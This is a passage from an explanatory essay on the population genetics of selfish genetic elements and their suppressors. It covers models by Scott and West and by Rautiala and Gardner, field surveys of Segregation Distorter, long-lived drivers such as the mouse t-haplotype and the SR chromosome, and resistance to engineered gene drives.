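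While the distorter is rare, its carriers, nearly all with one copy, leave 1 − h times the usual number of offspring, and the distorter reaches 1 + t times its fair share of them. The number of copies therefore grows by a factor of (1 − h)(1 + t) each generation, which is greater than 1 when

t(1 − h) > h

The left side is the distorter's gain in transmission, and the right side is its loss from carriers having fewer offspring. Because one copy does as much harm as two, a distorter that can spread at all replaces the ordinary allele, unlike the driver in the running example.

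Now suppose that a suppressor appears at an unlinked locus. One copy silences the distorter completely and lowers fitness by c, but only in organisms that carry the distorter. If the distorter has already replaced the ordinary allele, an organism with the suppressor has fitness 1 − c and every other organism has fitness 1 − h. The suppressor spreads if

c < h

This condition is far easier to meet than the one in Veller's model, where an unlinked suppressor in the running example could spread only if it lowered fitness by less than 0.125 per cent. Against a distorter that lowers every carrier's fitness by 10 per cent, an unlinked suppressor can spread if it lowers fitness by anything less than 10 per cent. Veller's suppressor stops the bias but leaves the harm, so an organism with two copies of the driver is as unfit with the suppressor as without it. In Scott and West's model, silencing the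 distorter removes both the bias and the harm.

A suppressor's late arrival also matters less against a trait distorter than against an ordinary driver. Once an ordinary driver has replaced its rival, a suppressor has nothing left to hitchhike with. A trait distorter that has replaced its rival still harms every organism, so a suppressor gains in all of them.

Once the suppressor is common, the distorter has lost its advantage but suppression still reduces its carriers' fitness, so selection removes the distorter. If the suppressor is active and reduces fitness even in organisms without the distorter, it spreads to the whole population, and the silenced distorter may persist because it no longer affects fitness. Scott and West use this to answer an older objection, that mating would keep separating distorters from their suppressors and so expose the distortion again. Either nearly every organism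 has the suppressor or almost none has the distorter, so matings within a population should rarely expose the distortion, though crosses between populations or species can.

In Scott and West's main example, t = 0.87k, the harm is h = 0.9 × k^1.5 and the cost of suppression is c = 0.15. The harm equals the cost of suppression at k ≈ 0.30, where k^1.5 is one sixth.

| Size of distortion (k) | Share of offspring inheriting it from a one-copy parent | Fitness lost | Does the distorter spread? | Does a suppressor then spread? | Distortion that remains |
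|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 2.8% | Yes | No | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 8.0% | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 14.8% | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 22.8% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 31.8% | No | – | 0 |

The remaining distortion rises with k up to the threshold and then drops to zero. A distorter just below the threshold does the most lasting damage, permanently reducing every organism's fitness by almost 15 per cent, while one that is a third stronger disappears. Above about k = 0.47, the distorter harms its carriers too much to spread even without a suppressor.

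A suppression cost of 15 per cent is much higher than Scott and West expect in nature. If c were 1 per cent, the threshold would be about k = 0.05, and no lasting distortion could reduce fitness by more than 1 per cent.

Stronger distorters also disappear faster. When the distorter has replaced the ordinary allele and its suppressor is still rare, the suppressor becomes about 10 per cent more common each generation at k = 0.4, which doubles its frequency in about seven generations. At k = 0.31 it becomes only 0.6 per cent more common each generation, and doubling takes about 110 generations. Scott and West found exceptions where stronger distortion greatly increases transmission but does hardly any more harm.

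### Selection for stronger distortion

The strength of a distorter can itself evolve. Suppose that a distorter has replaced the ordinary allele and a mutation produces a version that shifts the trait further. Scott and West assume that the stronger version determines the trait in organisms with one copy of each. Its advantage in transmission is the difference between the two values of t, and its disadvantage is the difference between the two values of h. It spreads if

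(increase in t) × (1 − new h) > increase in h

If mutations change a distorter's strength only slightly, it becomes stronger until the next small increase in transmission exactly balances the next small increase in harm. Scott and West call this point the target strength. It depends on how quickly the added harm catches up with the added transmission, not on the cost of suppression. Selection can therefore carry a distorter past the strength at which suppressors begin to spread, because a stronger version outcompetes a weaker one even if a suppressor will spread later.

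One simulation used t = k, h = k/2 and c = 0.1. In this case, suppressors spread once k is above 0.2, which is below the target of k = 1. That is the maximum, where a parent with one copy of the distorter passes it to all its offspring. The simulated population had 2,000 organisms, and the distorter and suppressor could each take any strength between 0 and 1. On average over 100 runs, both grew stronger at first, and then the distorters vanished.

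Selection does not always push a distorter that far. If a distorter at its target strength reduces fitness by less than suppression does, it stops evolving while it is still too weak for suppressors to spread. The functions in the table above give this result. Their target is k ≈ 0.301, where distortion reduces fitness by 14.9 per cent, and suppressors spread only when the reduction exceeds 15 per cent. They would spread at this target if suppression reduced fitness slightly less. The result also depends on how alleles combine. If an organism with two distorters of different strengths shows the average of their effects, the target for the same functions rises to about 0.59, well into the range where suppressors spread. Large mutations can also push a distorter past its target.

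Scott and West expect real suppressors to reduce fitness little enough that most distorters cross the threshold. Their claim that distorters evolve towards their own suppression fails for any distorter below the threshold, so the main uncertainty is how much suppressors reduce fitness.

### How large the minority is

In the models so far, a suppressor is present whenever selection favours it. In reality, a population has to wait for the right mutation, and new distorters may keep arising in the meantime. Scott and West therefore built a second set of models in which the size of the cabal matters.

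Which loci belong to the cabal, and which to the commonwealth, depends on the trait and on the direction of the distortion. Genes on a Y chromosome form a cabal over the sex ratio, because they gain from extra sons, but most of them have the same interest as the rest of the genome in how well the animal finds food. Scott and West use these symbols:

- γ is the number of loci in the genome.
- θ is the fraction of those loci that belong to the cabal. It cannot exceed 1/2, since Scott and West define the organism's interest as that of the majority.
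- ρD is the probability, per generation, that a given cabal locus produces a new distorter.
- ρS is the probability, per generation, that a given commonwealth locus produces a suppressor of the current distorter.

A new distorter appears every 1/(θγρD) generations on average. Its suppressor follows after a further 1/((1 − θ)γρS) generations. If genes spread quickly compared with these waiting times, the trait is distorted by k until the suppressor arrives and by nothing from then until the next distorter. The long-run average distortion is k multiplied by the first period's share of the cycle:

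kθρD / ((1 − θ)ρS)

Scott and West considered a genome of a million loci with both probabilities set at one in 100 billion. If the cabal is 4 per cent of the genome, a distorter arises every 2.5 million generations and its suppressor follows about 104,000 generations later. The trait is distorted one twenty-fourth of the time, so a distorter with k = 0.6 gives an average distortion of 0.025. If the cabal is half the genome, a distorter and a suppressor each take 200,000 generations to appear. Each suppressor then arrives just as the next distorter does, so the average distortion is the full 0.6.

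Scott and West estimated the size of some real cabals by dividing the number of genes in the cabal by the number in the genome.

| Cabal | What it would favour | Share of the genome (θ) | Average distortion if k = 0.6 and mutation rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* | More sons | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Plasmids in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (average over strains) | More shared secretions | 0.036 | 0.022 |
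| X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus in human females | More daughters | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| A cabal of half the genome | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The formula applies only to distorters harmful enough for suppressors to spread. Weaker ones distort the trait all the time, however small the cabal. If t = k, h = k/2 and c = 0.1, a distorter with k = 0.19 reduces every organism's fitness by 9.5 per cent indefinitely. One with k = 0.6 reduces it by 30 per cent, but if the cabal is 4 per cent of the genome, it does so only a twenty-fourth of the time. The average loss is then 1.25 per cent, much less than under the weaker distorter. A large majority protects the organism against strong distorters, but weak ones can be suppressed only if suppression itself reduces fitness very little.

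### Why genome size usually cancels out

The number of loci, γ, does not appear in the formula. Doubling it halves the wait for both a distorter and its suppressor, so the trait is distorted for the same share of the time. Doubling the mutation rate across the whole genome has the same effect.

This cancellation works as long as each distorter disappears before the next one arises, which is nearly always true for a small cabal. When the cabal approaches half of the genome, new distorters can arise before suppressors have removed the old ones. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate then puts more distorters in the population at once, and the average depends on how they interact.

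Scott and West simulated two kinds of distorter, running each setting 36 times for 30,000 generations. Low-sophistication distorters are partly vulnerable to suppressors that evolved against other distorters, and they do full harm to the organism even when a stronger distorter overrides their effect on the trait. High-sophistication distorters are vulnerable only to their own suppressor and do 60 per cent as much harm when overridden. When the cabal was half the genome, larger genomes had less distortion with low-sophistication distorters and more with high-sophistication ones. When the cabal was a tenth of the genome, distortion was small and genome size had little influence. When the strength of each distorter could also evolve, average distortion returned close to the value given by the formula, because stronger distorters disappeared sooner and overlapped less.

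### Is suppression cheap?

Scott and West argue that suppression reduces fitness very little, based on how known suppressors work. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked gene called *Dox* disables sperm that carry a Y chromosome, and a suppressor called *Nmy* causes the cell to destroy the RNA copies of *Dox* before they can make any protein. Silencing one gene this way should take very little energy, and the same amount whether the protein would have distorted the trait a little or a lot. This is a reasonable inference, but it is not a measurement of fitness.

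The assumption that suppression has a constant cost may also be wrong. Presgraves and colleagues describe drive genes that have multiplied into many copies, which presumably raises their output and sometimes lets them escape suppression. If silencing many copies costs more than silencing one, stronger distorters will cost more to suppress, and some could escape.

Scott and West find that greater harm generally favours suppression. In the 2004 model, however, autosomal suppressors fail against a very harmful driving X.

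### Are suppressors easy to reach by mutation?

The average distortion is proportional to ρD/ρS, so if suppressors are ten times harder to produce than distorters, there is ten times as much distortion as when the two are equally hard to produce. For a cabal of 4 per cent, suppressor mutations could be up to 24 times rarer per locus than distorter mutations before the trait was distorted all the time. For the fly's Y chromosome, they could be about a thousand times rarer. These margins are the clearest measure of how much a large majority helps, and they show that its advantage has a limit.

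There is good evidence that some suppressors arise easily. Presgraves and colleagues note that they often derive from the drivers themselves. *Nmy* is a copy of *Dox* that moved to another chromosome and acquired an inverted repeat. Its RNA therefore folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into short pieces that match *Dox*. In maize, some ordinary copies of chromosome 10 carry broken copies of a gene that the driving version needs, and small RNAs from these may silence it. Some fission yeast strains have *wtf* genes that have lost the poison but kept the antidote. In each case the driver's own sequence supplied the raw material for resistance.

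But some drivers seem to have no suppressor. Presgraves and colleagues name the mouse *t*-haplotype, for which they cite one possible exception, and the driving X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Both appear to be ancient, so it is unclear why suppressors have not arisen. The driving X distorts the sex ratio, so it is the kind of gene that Scott and West's models cover.

The formula also leaves out the chance loss of new mutations. With t = k, h = k/2 and c = 0.1, a distorter with k = 0.21 begins with an advantage of about 8 per cent, and its suppressor with about 0.6 per cent. By Haldane's rule, the distorter is roughly fifteen times as likely to become established, so the true average distortion would be well above the formula's. At k = 0.6 the suppressor has the larger advantage, 29 per cent to the distorter's 12. Scott and West's simulations largely avoid this problem, because once a locus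 can produce a suppressor by mutation, it keeps doing so.

### Is there one suppressor for each distorter?

In the simplest models, each distorter faces a single suppressor that silences it completely, and a stronger version of the distorter is just as vulnerable to it. Scott and West justify the second assumption by the similarity of the two versions' DNA sequences. In real conflicts, several suppressors may act against one driver, as *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025) documents in a wild-derived population of flies. Drivers also evolve ways around suppression, and *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (2026) describes drive systems that have come to involve enhancers and suppressors across the genome.

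Presgraves and colleagues report that *Drosophila simulans* has five *Dox*-like genes on its X chromosome and that two closely related species have twelve each. Each species also has two autosomal genes whose small RNAs are predicted to silence different subsets of these *Dox*-like genes. One suppressor can thus silence several distorters, which helps the majority. But a distorter that changes enough to escape suppression counts as a new one, so frequent escapes would raise ρD and with it the average distortion.

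Scott and West's models also assume that the strongest active distorter sets the trait and weaker ones add nothing to the shift. Suppose instead that the shifts add up, that suppression lowers fitness by 1 per cent, and that ten distorters each have k = 0.04. With h = 0.9 × k^1.5, one distorter alone would lower fitness by 0.7 per cent, too little for a suppressor to spread. Ten together would shift the trait by 0.4 and lower fitness by 22.8 per cent. Silencing any one of them would then recover more than 3 per cent, so suppressors would spread. If harm were proportional to the shift, however, silencing one would always recover only 0.7 per cent. No suppressor would spread, and the ten together would continue to lower fitness by about 7 per cent.

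Scott and West claim that the most common outcome is little distortion, not that appreciable distortion never evolves or that biological details never matter.

### A conflict without an off switch

In the models above, a suppressor can switch a distorter off. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, consider a conflict in which neither side can switch the other off. Two blocs of genes favour different values of a trait. Each new mutation belongs to one bloc with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p, and it spreads if it brings the trait closer to its own bloc's preferred value, regardless of the effect on the other bloc.

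The trait never settles, and it can move outside the range the two blocs disagree about. Suppose one bloc's best value is 0, the other's is 1, and the trait is at 0.5. A mutation from the first bloc spreads if it moves the trait anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, say to −0.4. From there, a mutation from the second bloc spreads if it moves the trait anywhere between −0.4 and 2.4, say to 2.3. Both blocs would now do better if the trait returned to 1. If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to put the trait outside the disputed range as inside it.

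Conflict over one trait can also harm traits that the blocs agree on, because a mutation that improves the disputed trait enough will spread even if it slightly worsens another. Rautiala and Gardner found that this does not happen when each mutation affects only one trait. If mutations affect two or more traits and the blocs are evenly matched, each bloc ends up on average further from its own best value than it would be at the other bloc's best value. Each would therefore do better in the long run if the other had its way completely. Selection cannot bring that about, because giving way would usually make a bloc worse off at the next step.

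Scott and West's distorters disappear once suppressors spread, so their model allows long periods of calm that Rautiala and Gardner's does not. Both models lead to the same conclusion about the balance of power. Rautiala and Gardner's numerical results suggest that the average damage is greatest when p is 1/2 and declines as either bloc controls more mutations. Imprinted genes are active only when they come from one particular parent, and those active from the mother are often about as numerous as those active from the father. Rautiala and Gardner suggest this balance may help explain why disorders involving imprinted genes are often severe.

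## Do suppressors hold drivers down in nature?

Suppressors probably do hold drivers down in some species. Most of the fruit fly strains tested from one North Carolina population carry something that weakens Segregation Distorter, the best-studied driver in that species. Two ancient and apparently unsuppressed drivers, the mouse *t*-haplotype and the driving X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, fit Leigh's idea less well.

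### Segregation Distorter and its target

Segregation Distorter lies on chromosome 2 of *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its killer gene is a shortened duplicate of a gene that helps move molecules into and out of the cell nucleus. The gene kills sperm that carry Responder, a block of repeated DNA on the partner chromosome. Each repeat is about 120 DNA letters long, and chromosomes with more repeats are more vulnerable. Those with fewer than about 100 are safe, and the driving chromosome has a Responder that the killer does not attack.

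Despite its advantage in inheritance, Segregation Distorter occurs at a frequency below 10 per cent in most populations of the species worldwide. Flies might have lost the driver's target, or they might carry suppressors elsewhere in the genome. The driver might also harm its carriers so much that it cannot spread further.

Ching-Ho Chang and colleagues distinguished the effects of lost targets from those of suppressors in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (preprint October 2025; *Genetics* 2026). They used 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in Raleigh, North Carolina. Flies within an inbred strain are nearly identical genetically, so tests on a few males can represent the whole strain.

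Chang and colleagues first estimated the number of Responder repeats in each strain by three methods, which gave averages of 946, 1,355 and 1,782. Only two strains appeared to have fewer than 100 repeats, and only by one method, but both resisted the driver in crosses. The other 88 strains have a target the driver should be able to attack, so the loss of targets cannot explain why the driver is rare. The researchers suggest that flies keep the repeats because losing them lowers fitness.

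### What the crosses found

A son gets his X chromosome from his mother and his Y from his father, so crossing two stocks in both directions shows whether an effect comes from the X. Chang and colleagues crossed each strain with a laboratory stock that carries a Segregation Distorter chromosome from Wisconsin. Sons had the strain's X if their mother came from the strain, and an X from the laboratory stock, which has no suppressors, if their father did. In both crosses, the sons they tested had one copy of chromosome 2 with the driver and one from the strain.

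The researchers then mated these sons to ordinary females and counted the offspring that inherited the driver. The driving chromosome also carries a mutation that curls the wings, so they could recognise these offspring by sight. Without suppression, all the offspring inherit the driver. The researchers took a share below 90 per cent as a sign of suppression.

| Strains | What the count means |
|---|---|
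| 2 of 90 | The strain's own target is probably too short for the driver to attack |
| 74 of the other 88 | The strain weakens drive when its X and its other chromosomes are all tested together |
| 51 of 88 | The strain still weakens drive without its own X |
| 46 of 88 | Drive is significantly weaker with the strain's own X than without it |

The best estimate is that 74 strains, or 84 per cent, resist this driver by some means other than a missing target. The count of 51 may include strains with no true suppressor but a moderately sensitive target, since drive was weaker in strains with fewer repeats. The count of 46 is probably too low, because a strong suppressor on another chromosome can hide the effect of one on the X.

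The preprint's abstract gives another count, 52 of 90, for strains with suppressors on the X or the autosomes. By that description the number should be close to 74, but 52 is much closer to 51, and Chang and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at it. The abstract of the published paper replaces the count with "over half" of the strains.

No strain had a suppressor on its Y. Drive was as strong or stronger in sons with the strain's own Y, which is unsurprising because the Y carries only about a thousandth of the fly's genes. An earlier survey, *Meiotic drive in natural populations of Drosophila melanogaster 9* (Hartl, 1970), found much the same pattern in flies from Madison, Wisconsin, with no suppressors on the Y and suppressors on 85 per cent of X chromosomes.

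To confirm that some suppressors lie on the autosomes, Chang and colleagues extracted single chromosomes from strains that had suppressed drive even without their own X. Six of nine second chromosomes and three of seven third chromosomes weakened drive. From this they estimate that 39 per cent of second chromosomes and 25 per cent of third chromosomes in the population can weaken drive. A wild male with the driver has one X, one ordinary second chromosome and two third chromosomes. If suppressors occur independently on each, the chance that he has none is about 0.48 × 0.61 × 0.75², or one in six.

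The X and the third chromosome are unlinked to Segregation Distorter, so the suppressors there belong to Leigh's parliament. Veller's calculation predicts this. Segregation Distorter acts only on sperm, so its average δ is close to 0.5, and at that strength having more than two equal chromosomes makes unlinked suppression more likely. This fly has three large chromosomes and a tiny fourth. Some suppressors on second chromosomes may lie close enough to the driver's locus to belong to Veller's party.

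### How much a suppressor gains

Chang and colleagues also mapped one strong suppressor on the X. They let the X from a resistant strain recombine with an ordinary X, and tested 239 of the resulting chromosomes in males with the driver. The chromosomes fell into two groups, one where about 55 per cent of offspring inherited the driver and one where nearly all did. This points to a single main locus, which they narrowed to a stretch containing 88 genes.

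Males with the driver and this suppressor left an average of 225 offspring, while males with the driver alone left 104. The driver had more than halved male fertility by killing half of the sperm, and the suppressor restored it. The suppressor therefore benefits directly from the extra offspring, in addition to the slow hitchhiking gain in Veller's model.

The direct gain can be much larger. Suppose that 5 per cent of males carry the driver, and that the suppressor gives them as many offspring as males without it. The suppressor then saves these males 121 of every 225 offspring, or 54 per cent. Only a third of X chromosomes are in males, so its average advantage is about 0.9 per cent per generation. That is seven times the advantage of the unlinked suppressor in the running example, even though the driver is ten times rarer here. The estimate depends on laboratory conditions in which each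 male had two females to himself, and sperm loss may matter more or less in the wild.

The population must have several suppressors on the X, including the mapped one. Chang and colleagues found 4,983 DNA differences near the mapped suppressor that were absent from every strain without suppressors, but none of them occurred in more than half of the 39 strains with a strong X-linked suppressor. Having several suppressors may also explain why a scan of the whole genome detected none on the X, as each one is hard to detect when others produce the same effect.

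### Did the driver cause its suppressors to spread?

A survey of living flies can show which suppressors are common, but not how they became common. The mapped suppressor has an advantage in males with the driver, so it is plausible that the driver caused it to spread. But suppressors are also common in some populations that lack the driver, including one in Texas, although Chang and colleagues cite Japan as a place without the driver where suppressors are not common. The Texan suppressors might remain from a time when the driver was present. They might equally be variants that spread for some other reason and happen to interfere with the driver, since disrupting any of many genes can change how strongly it drives. Nobody yet knows the origin of any of these suppressors.

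It is also uncertain how much of the driver's rarity the suppressors explain. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) calls them a major force limiting its spread, although Larracuente is also an author of the survey. The survey tested only one version of Segregation Distorter, and earlier work had shown that a suppressor may work well against one version and poorly against another. It also did not test whether the driver is rarer in populations where suppressors are more common.

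The driver's harmful effects might keep it rare without much help from suppressors. Wong and Holman (2020), in *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter*, found that three versions of the driver harm their carriers to different degrees. In some crosses, parents with the driver had less fit offspring even when the offspring did not inherit it. Adding such effects to a population model brought the driver's predicted frequency closer to what biologists see in the wild. Chang and colleagues attribute the driver's rarity to suppressors and these effects together, so the word "halt" in their title is stronger than their evidence.

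Biologists have better evidence of cause and effect in the related species *Drosophila simulans*, because they watched a driver and its suppressors spread. The driver, called Paris, lies on the X chromosome and makes males father mostly daughters. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how it spread out of south-east Africa over about two decades, reaching populations in the Indian Ocean and Egypt. These populations soon had far more females than males. A few years later, suppressors on the autosomes and the Y spread through the same populations and brought the sex ratio back to normal. This sequence repeated in one population after another, which is hard to explain unless the driver caused the suppressors to spread.

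### Two drivers that have lasted

Paris and its suppressors behave as the models predict, but some other drivers have not. One is the *t*-haplotype, a version of a large part of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring, because sperm without it swim badly. Mice with two copies die as embryos or are sterile, depending on the version. Presgraves and colleagues report that the share of mice carrying one copy ranges from zero to about 30 per cent across wild populations.

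The other driver is an X chromosome called SR in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a woodland fly of western North America. Males with SR father only daughters, apart from the occasional sterile son. SR reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the US-Mexico border, becomes rarer further north and is absent in Canada. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky recorded this pattern between the 1930s and the 1950s, and it is the same today. The rearranged stretch of the SR chromosome is more than a million years old.

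Price and colleagues call the survival of these drivers a paradox. A strong driver should either replace its rival or lead suppressors to evolve, and these two have apparently done neither for a very long time. They think it unlikely that biologists have missed suppressors of SR, because large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s should have found them. Suppressors should also have spread to every population where SR occurs, as the suppressors of Paris are doing.

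They might be right about SR but wrong about other species. Their list of long-lasting sex-ratio drivers includes one in *Drosophila subobscura*, which is confined to North Africa and whose distribution has not changed since the 1960s. *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura* (Lyth, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports suppression in about 13.5 per cent of wild-derived samples from the North African populations. That is too little to remove the driver, but it means that a stable frequency does not prove that suppressors are absent.

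The known drivers are also an unrepresentative sample, because a fully suppressed driver has no visible effect until someone crosses its carriers with individuals that lack the suppressor. Geneticists have found three such hidden systems in *Drosophila simulans* alone. Long-lasting drivers without suppressors may therefore make up a smaller share of all drivers than of the known ones. That would make them weaker evidence against Leigh's argument as a general claim, but it would not explain why they have lasted without being suppressed.

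### Costs that balance the drive

The first part of the paradox, why these drivers do not replace their rivals, is fairly well explained. The *t*-haplotype does not take over mainly because mice with two copies die or are sterile, although this does not explain why the driver is so rare.

Take a version that kills embryos with two copies. Let y be the share of adults that carry one copy, and T the share of a carrier father's offspring that inherit it. Mothers pass it on fairly, so it is in y/2 of the eggs and Ty of the sperm. With random mating, a fraction Ty²/2 of embryos get two copies and die. The carriers' share of the survivors is then

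y′ = (y/2 + Ty − Ty²) / (1 − Ty²/2)

Setting y′ equal to y and solving gives the equilibrium

y = 1 − √(1/T − 1)

If T is 0.9, two-thirds of all adults should be carriers, and if T is 0.95, more than three-quarters should be. The highest frequencies in nature are less than half of those predicted, so something else must be keeping the *t*-haplotype down.

One likely cause is competition between sperm. Female mice often mate with several males (polyandry), and a male whose ordinary sperm are impaired does badly when his sperm compete with another male's. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (2020) gives this explanation for one wild population. A female carrier who mates only with a male carrier loses about 40 per cent of her litter, so polyandry ought to benefit her greatly. Yet the study found no sign in 682 litters that selection was making females more polyandrous,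 possibly because only about 1 per cent of matings in the population were between two carriers. Larracuente and colleagues report that a new model of the *t*-haplotype with added ecological factors matches the frequencies in nature much better than older models do.

Polyandry also restrains SR without switching it off. Males with SR transfer fewer sperm and father fewer of the offspring when a female mates again. Females remate more often in the north of the fly's range, where SR is rare, than in the south, where it is common. In the laboratory, females kept with SR males evolved to mate more often, and polyandry made SR less likely to drive a population extinct. It is not clear that genes for remating became common because they restrain SR, since nobody knows why polyandry varies from north to south.

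Models suggest that polyandry alone cannot keep SR at a stable frequency, so Price and colleagues add a second disadvantage. In their experiments, females with two copies of SR had fewer than half as many offspring as females with one copy or none, which did equally well. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* (Fisher, White and colleagues, 2025) also reports that females with two copies had the fewest offspring, but that females with one copy had the most. In the same study, males with SR and females with two copies died more often than other flies, with or without exposure to a pesticide. The studies disagree about females with one copy, but in both, SR loses more as it becomes more common and more females have two copies, which is enough to hold it at an intermediate frequency.

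### Why has nothing suppressed them?

This harm to carriers does not explain the lack of suppressors. If anything, it should favour suppressors, but how strongly depends on how common the driver is, and the harm also keeps the driver rare. With T at 0.9, the average δ of the *t*-haplotype over both sexes is 0.4. If one mouse in ten is a carrier, the driver makes up 5 per cent of the alleles at its locus, and Veller's formula gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of only about 0.2 per cent per generation. If three in ten are carriers, the advantage is between 1 and 2 per cent. The formula assumes that only mice with two copies of the driver suffer, so it would understate the advantage of a suppressor that also made a male's sperm more competitive.

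In mice, a suppressor that reduced its carriers' fitness by only half a per cent might spread where the *t*-haplotype is common but disappear where it is rare. No one has measured how much such a suppressor would reduce fitness, so this is only a possibility.

SR is much harder to explain this way. Where 30 per cent of fathers carry it and they have as many offspring as other fathers, only 35 per cent of all offspring are sons. By Milchtaich's formula, a male with SR and a complete suppressor then has 1.10 times the typical number of grandchildren, and a male with SR alone has 0.77 times. Half of the copies of an autosomal suppressor are in males, and 30 per cent of those males have SR, so its average advantage is about 5 per cent per generation. A suppressor would have to be very harmful to cancel this out. By Haldane's rule, about one new suppressor mutation in ten would escape early loss,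 and biologists estimate that populations of this fly number in the hundreds of thousands. Even if SR males have fewer offspring than this assumes, which would make the sex ratio less skewed, selection in the southern populations should be strong enough to spread a suppressor, so the mutation itself seems to be missing.

The species can evolve suppressors. An isolated subspecies in Colombia has a younger driver on its X, called Overdrive, and suppresses it completely. Geneticists discovered it only when they crossed the subspecies with flies from the United States and the few fertile sons fathered mostly daughters. Price and colleagues therefore suspected that SR has become unusually difficult to suppress. Over a million years it could have collected many genes that strengthen drive or overcome suppressors, all locked together on one stretch of chromosome. They doubted that SR is still in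 a cycle of new versions escaping old suppressors, because the chromosome's appearance, strength and distribution had stayed the same for so long.

Later work supports a slow version of that cycle. In *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of SR and concluded that the majority of the genome probably suppressed it once and that SR then escaped. According to the study's preprint, wild flies still carry suppressors that work against the ancestral version of SR. Ridges and colleagues think the present lack of suppression may be temporary, lasting until a new suppressor appears, and in the preprint they attribute the delay to a shortage of suitable mutations.

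Eighty years of observation covers roughly 500 generations of the fly, which is a short time for a process like this. In the genome that Scott and West used as an illustration, a suppressor arose about 104,000 generations after its distorter, or some 17,000 years at the same pace. Their mutation rates were only assumptions, but a wait that long would look like a permanent failure to anyone sampling flies during it. The *t*-haplotype is more puzzling because there is no comparable evidence that it was suppressed in the past.

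### Weak drive and *Stellate*

A driver might also last because it drives weakly. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, a set of genes on the Y chromosome normally silences *Stellate*, a multicopy gene on the X. When silencing partly fails, males father more daughters than sons, but the excess is modest and does not grow in proportion to the amount of Stellate protein. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, worked out why by following the protein through the two divisions of meiosis.

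In the first division, the protein usually ends up in only one of the two daughter cells, and in 64 to 82 per cent of those cases it is the cell with the Y chromosome. Sperm with the protein cannot pack their DNA properly and die, so more sperm with a Y are lost. When the cell with the protein divides again, about 80 per cent of the time only one of the two products receives it, so half of the sperm with a Y tend to escape. The most likely outcome is two working sperm with an X and one with a Y, which would make about 67 per cent of the offspring daughters. Counts from this study and an earlier one ranged from 56 to 82 per cent daughters, with an average of 73.

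Meng and Yamashita then modelled how different strengths of drive affect a population. Drivers that produced more than 75 per cent daughters led to extinction, because there were eventually too few males to fertilise the females. Weaker drivers also eventually replaced the ordinary X, but the population survived. Meng and Yamashita's average of 73 per cent is just under the threshold, and they propose that *Stellate* belongs to a new class of drivers with a built-in limit that prevents extinction.

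The closeness of the two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold depends on how many females a male can fertilise. Suppose he can fertilise a females, each female has b surviving offspring, and a fraction d of the offspring are daughters. Once there are more females than the males can fertilise, the number of males changes by a factor of ab(1 − d) each generation, so the population holds steady if this factor equals 1. A threshold of 75 per cent corresponds to ab = 4, for example if a male can fertilise two females with two surviving offspring each. If he could fertilise ten such females, the threshold would be 95 per cent. Meng and Yamashita acknowledge that other assumptions raise the threshold, and with a higher threshold, many drivers stronger than *Stellate* could also be safe.

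Weak drive also does not explain how a driver can escape suppression. The *t*-haplotype and SR are both strong drivers. *Stellate* is weak but has a suppressor, which males need because high *Stellate* activity makes them sterile. It makes sense that the suppressor is on the Y, because a male with 73 per cent daughters passes his Y to 27 per cent of his offspring instead of half, a loss of almost half its normal transmission.

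Larracuente and colleagues report new genetic evidence that *Stellate* is probably still driving in wild populations, although biologists long regarded it as a relic that its suppressor had silenced almost everywhere. Even a suppressor that selection favors so strongly may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

### Resistance to engineered drives

Engineered drives show how quickly a population can begin to resist a strong new driver. The most common design carries genes for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a short guide RNA that directs the cut to a chosen site on the partner chromosome. The cell usually repairs the break by copying the drive from the other chromosome. An organism that inherited one copy then has two in the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, and passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

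Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends back together instead, adding or losing a few DNA letters. The guide RNA no longer matches the altered site, so Cas9 cannot cut it again, and the site passes to offspring as a resistant allele. The drive therefore creates resistance to itself as it spreads. Price and colleagues note that resistance can arise in as little as one generation in experiments and models. Wild populations may also have resistant sites already, because individuals differ in their DNA.

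A resistant allele of this kind sits at the driver's own locus, on the rival chromosome, where Veller's model gives a suppressor its largest advantage. When paired with a complete drive, an ordinary allele reaches none of the offspring, while a resistant one reaches half. If the drive makes up half of the alleles at the locus, half of the ordinary alleles are paired with it, so a resistant allele leaves twice as many copies as an ordinary one, even before counting any harm the drive does to its carriers.

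Flies have responded to Segregation Distorter in the opposite way. Only two of the 90 North Carolina strains seem to have escaped through a change in the target, and most resist through suppressors elsewhere in the genome. If Chang and colleagues are right that losing Responder repeats harms flies, the difference comes from how much a change in the target harms its carrier. Designers of engineered drives use the same principle. They target sites where almost any change would disable an important gene, so most resistant alleles harm their carriers and only the rare changes that leave the gene working can spread.

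Some designs also try to leave less time for those rare changes to occur. *Sex distorter male drive for resistance-resilient population control* (2026) describes a drive for the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* that skews offspring towards males and disrupts a gene that females need. Females, in which selection favours a working resistant allele, then become scarce sooner. In the simulations, the number of fertile females fell after release under every design and then recovered as resistance evolved, but the recovery took longer under some designs than others.

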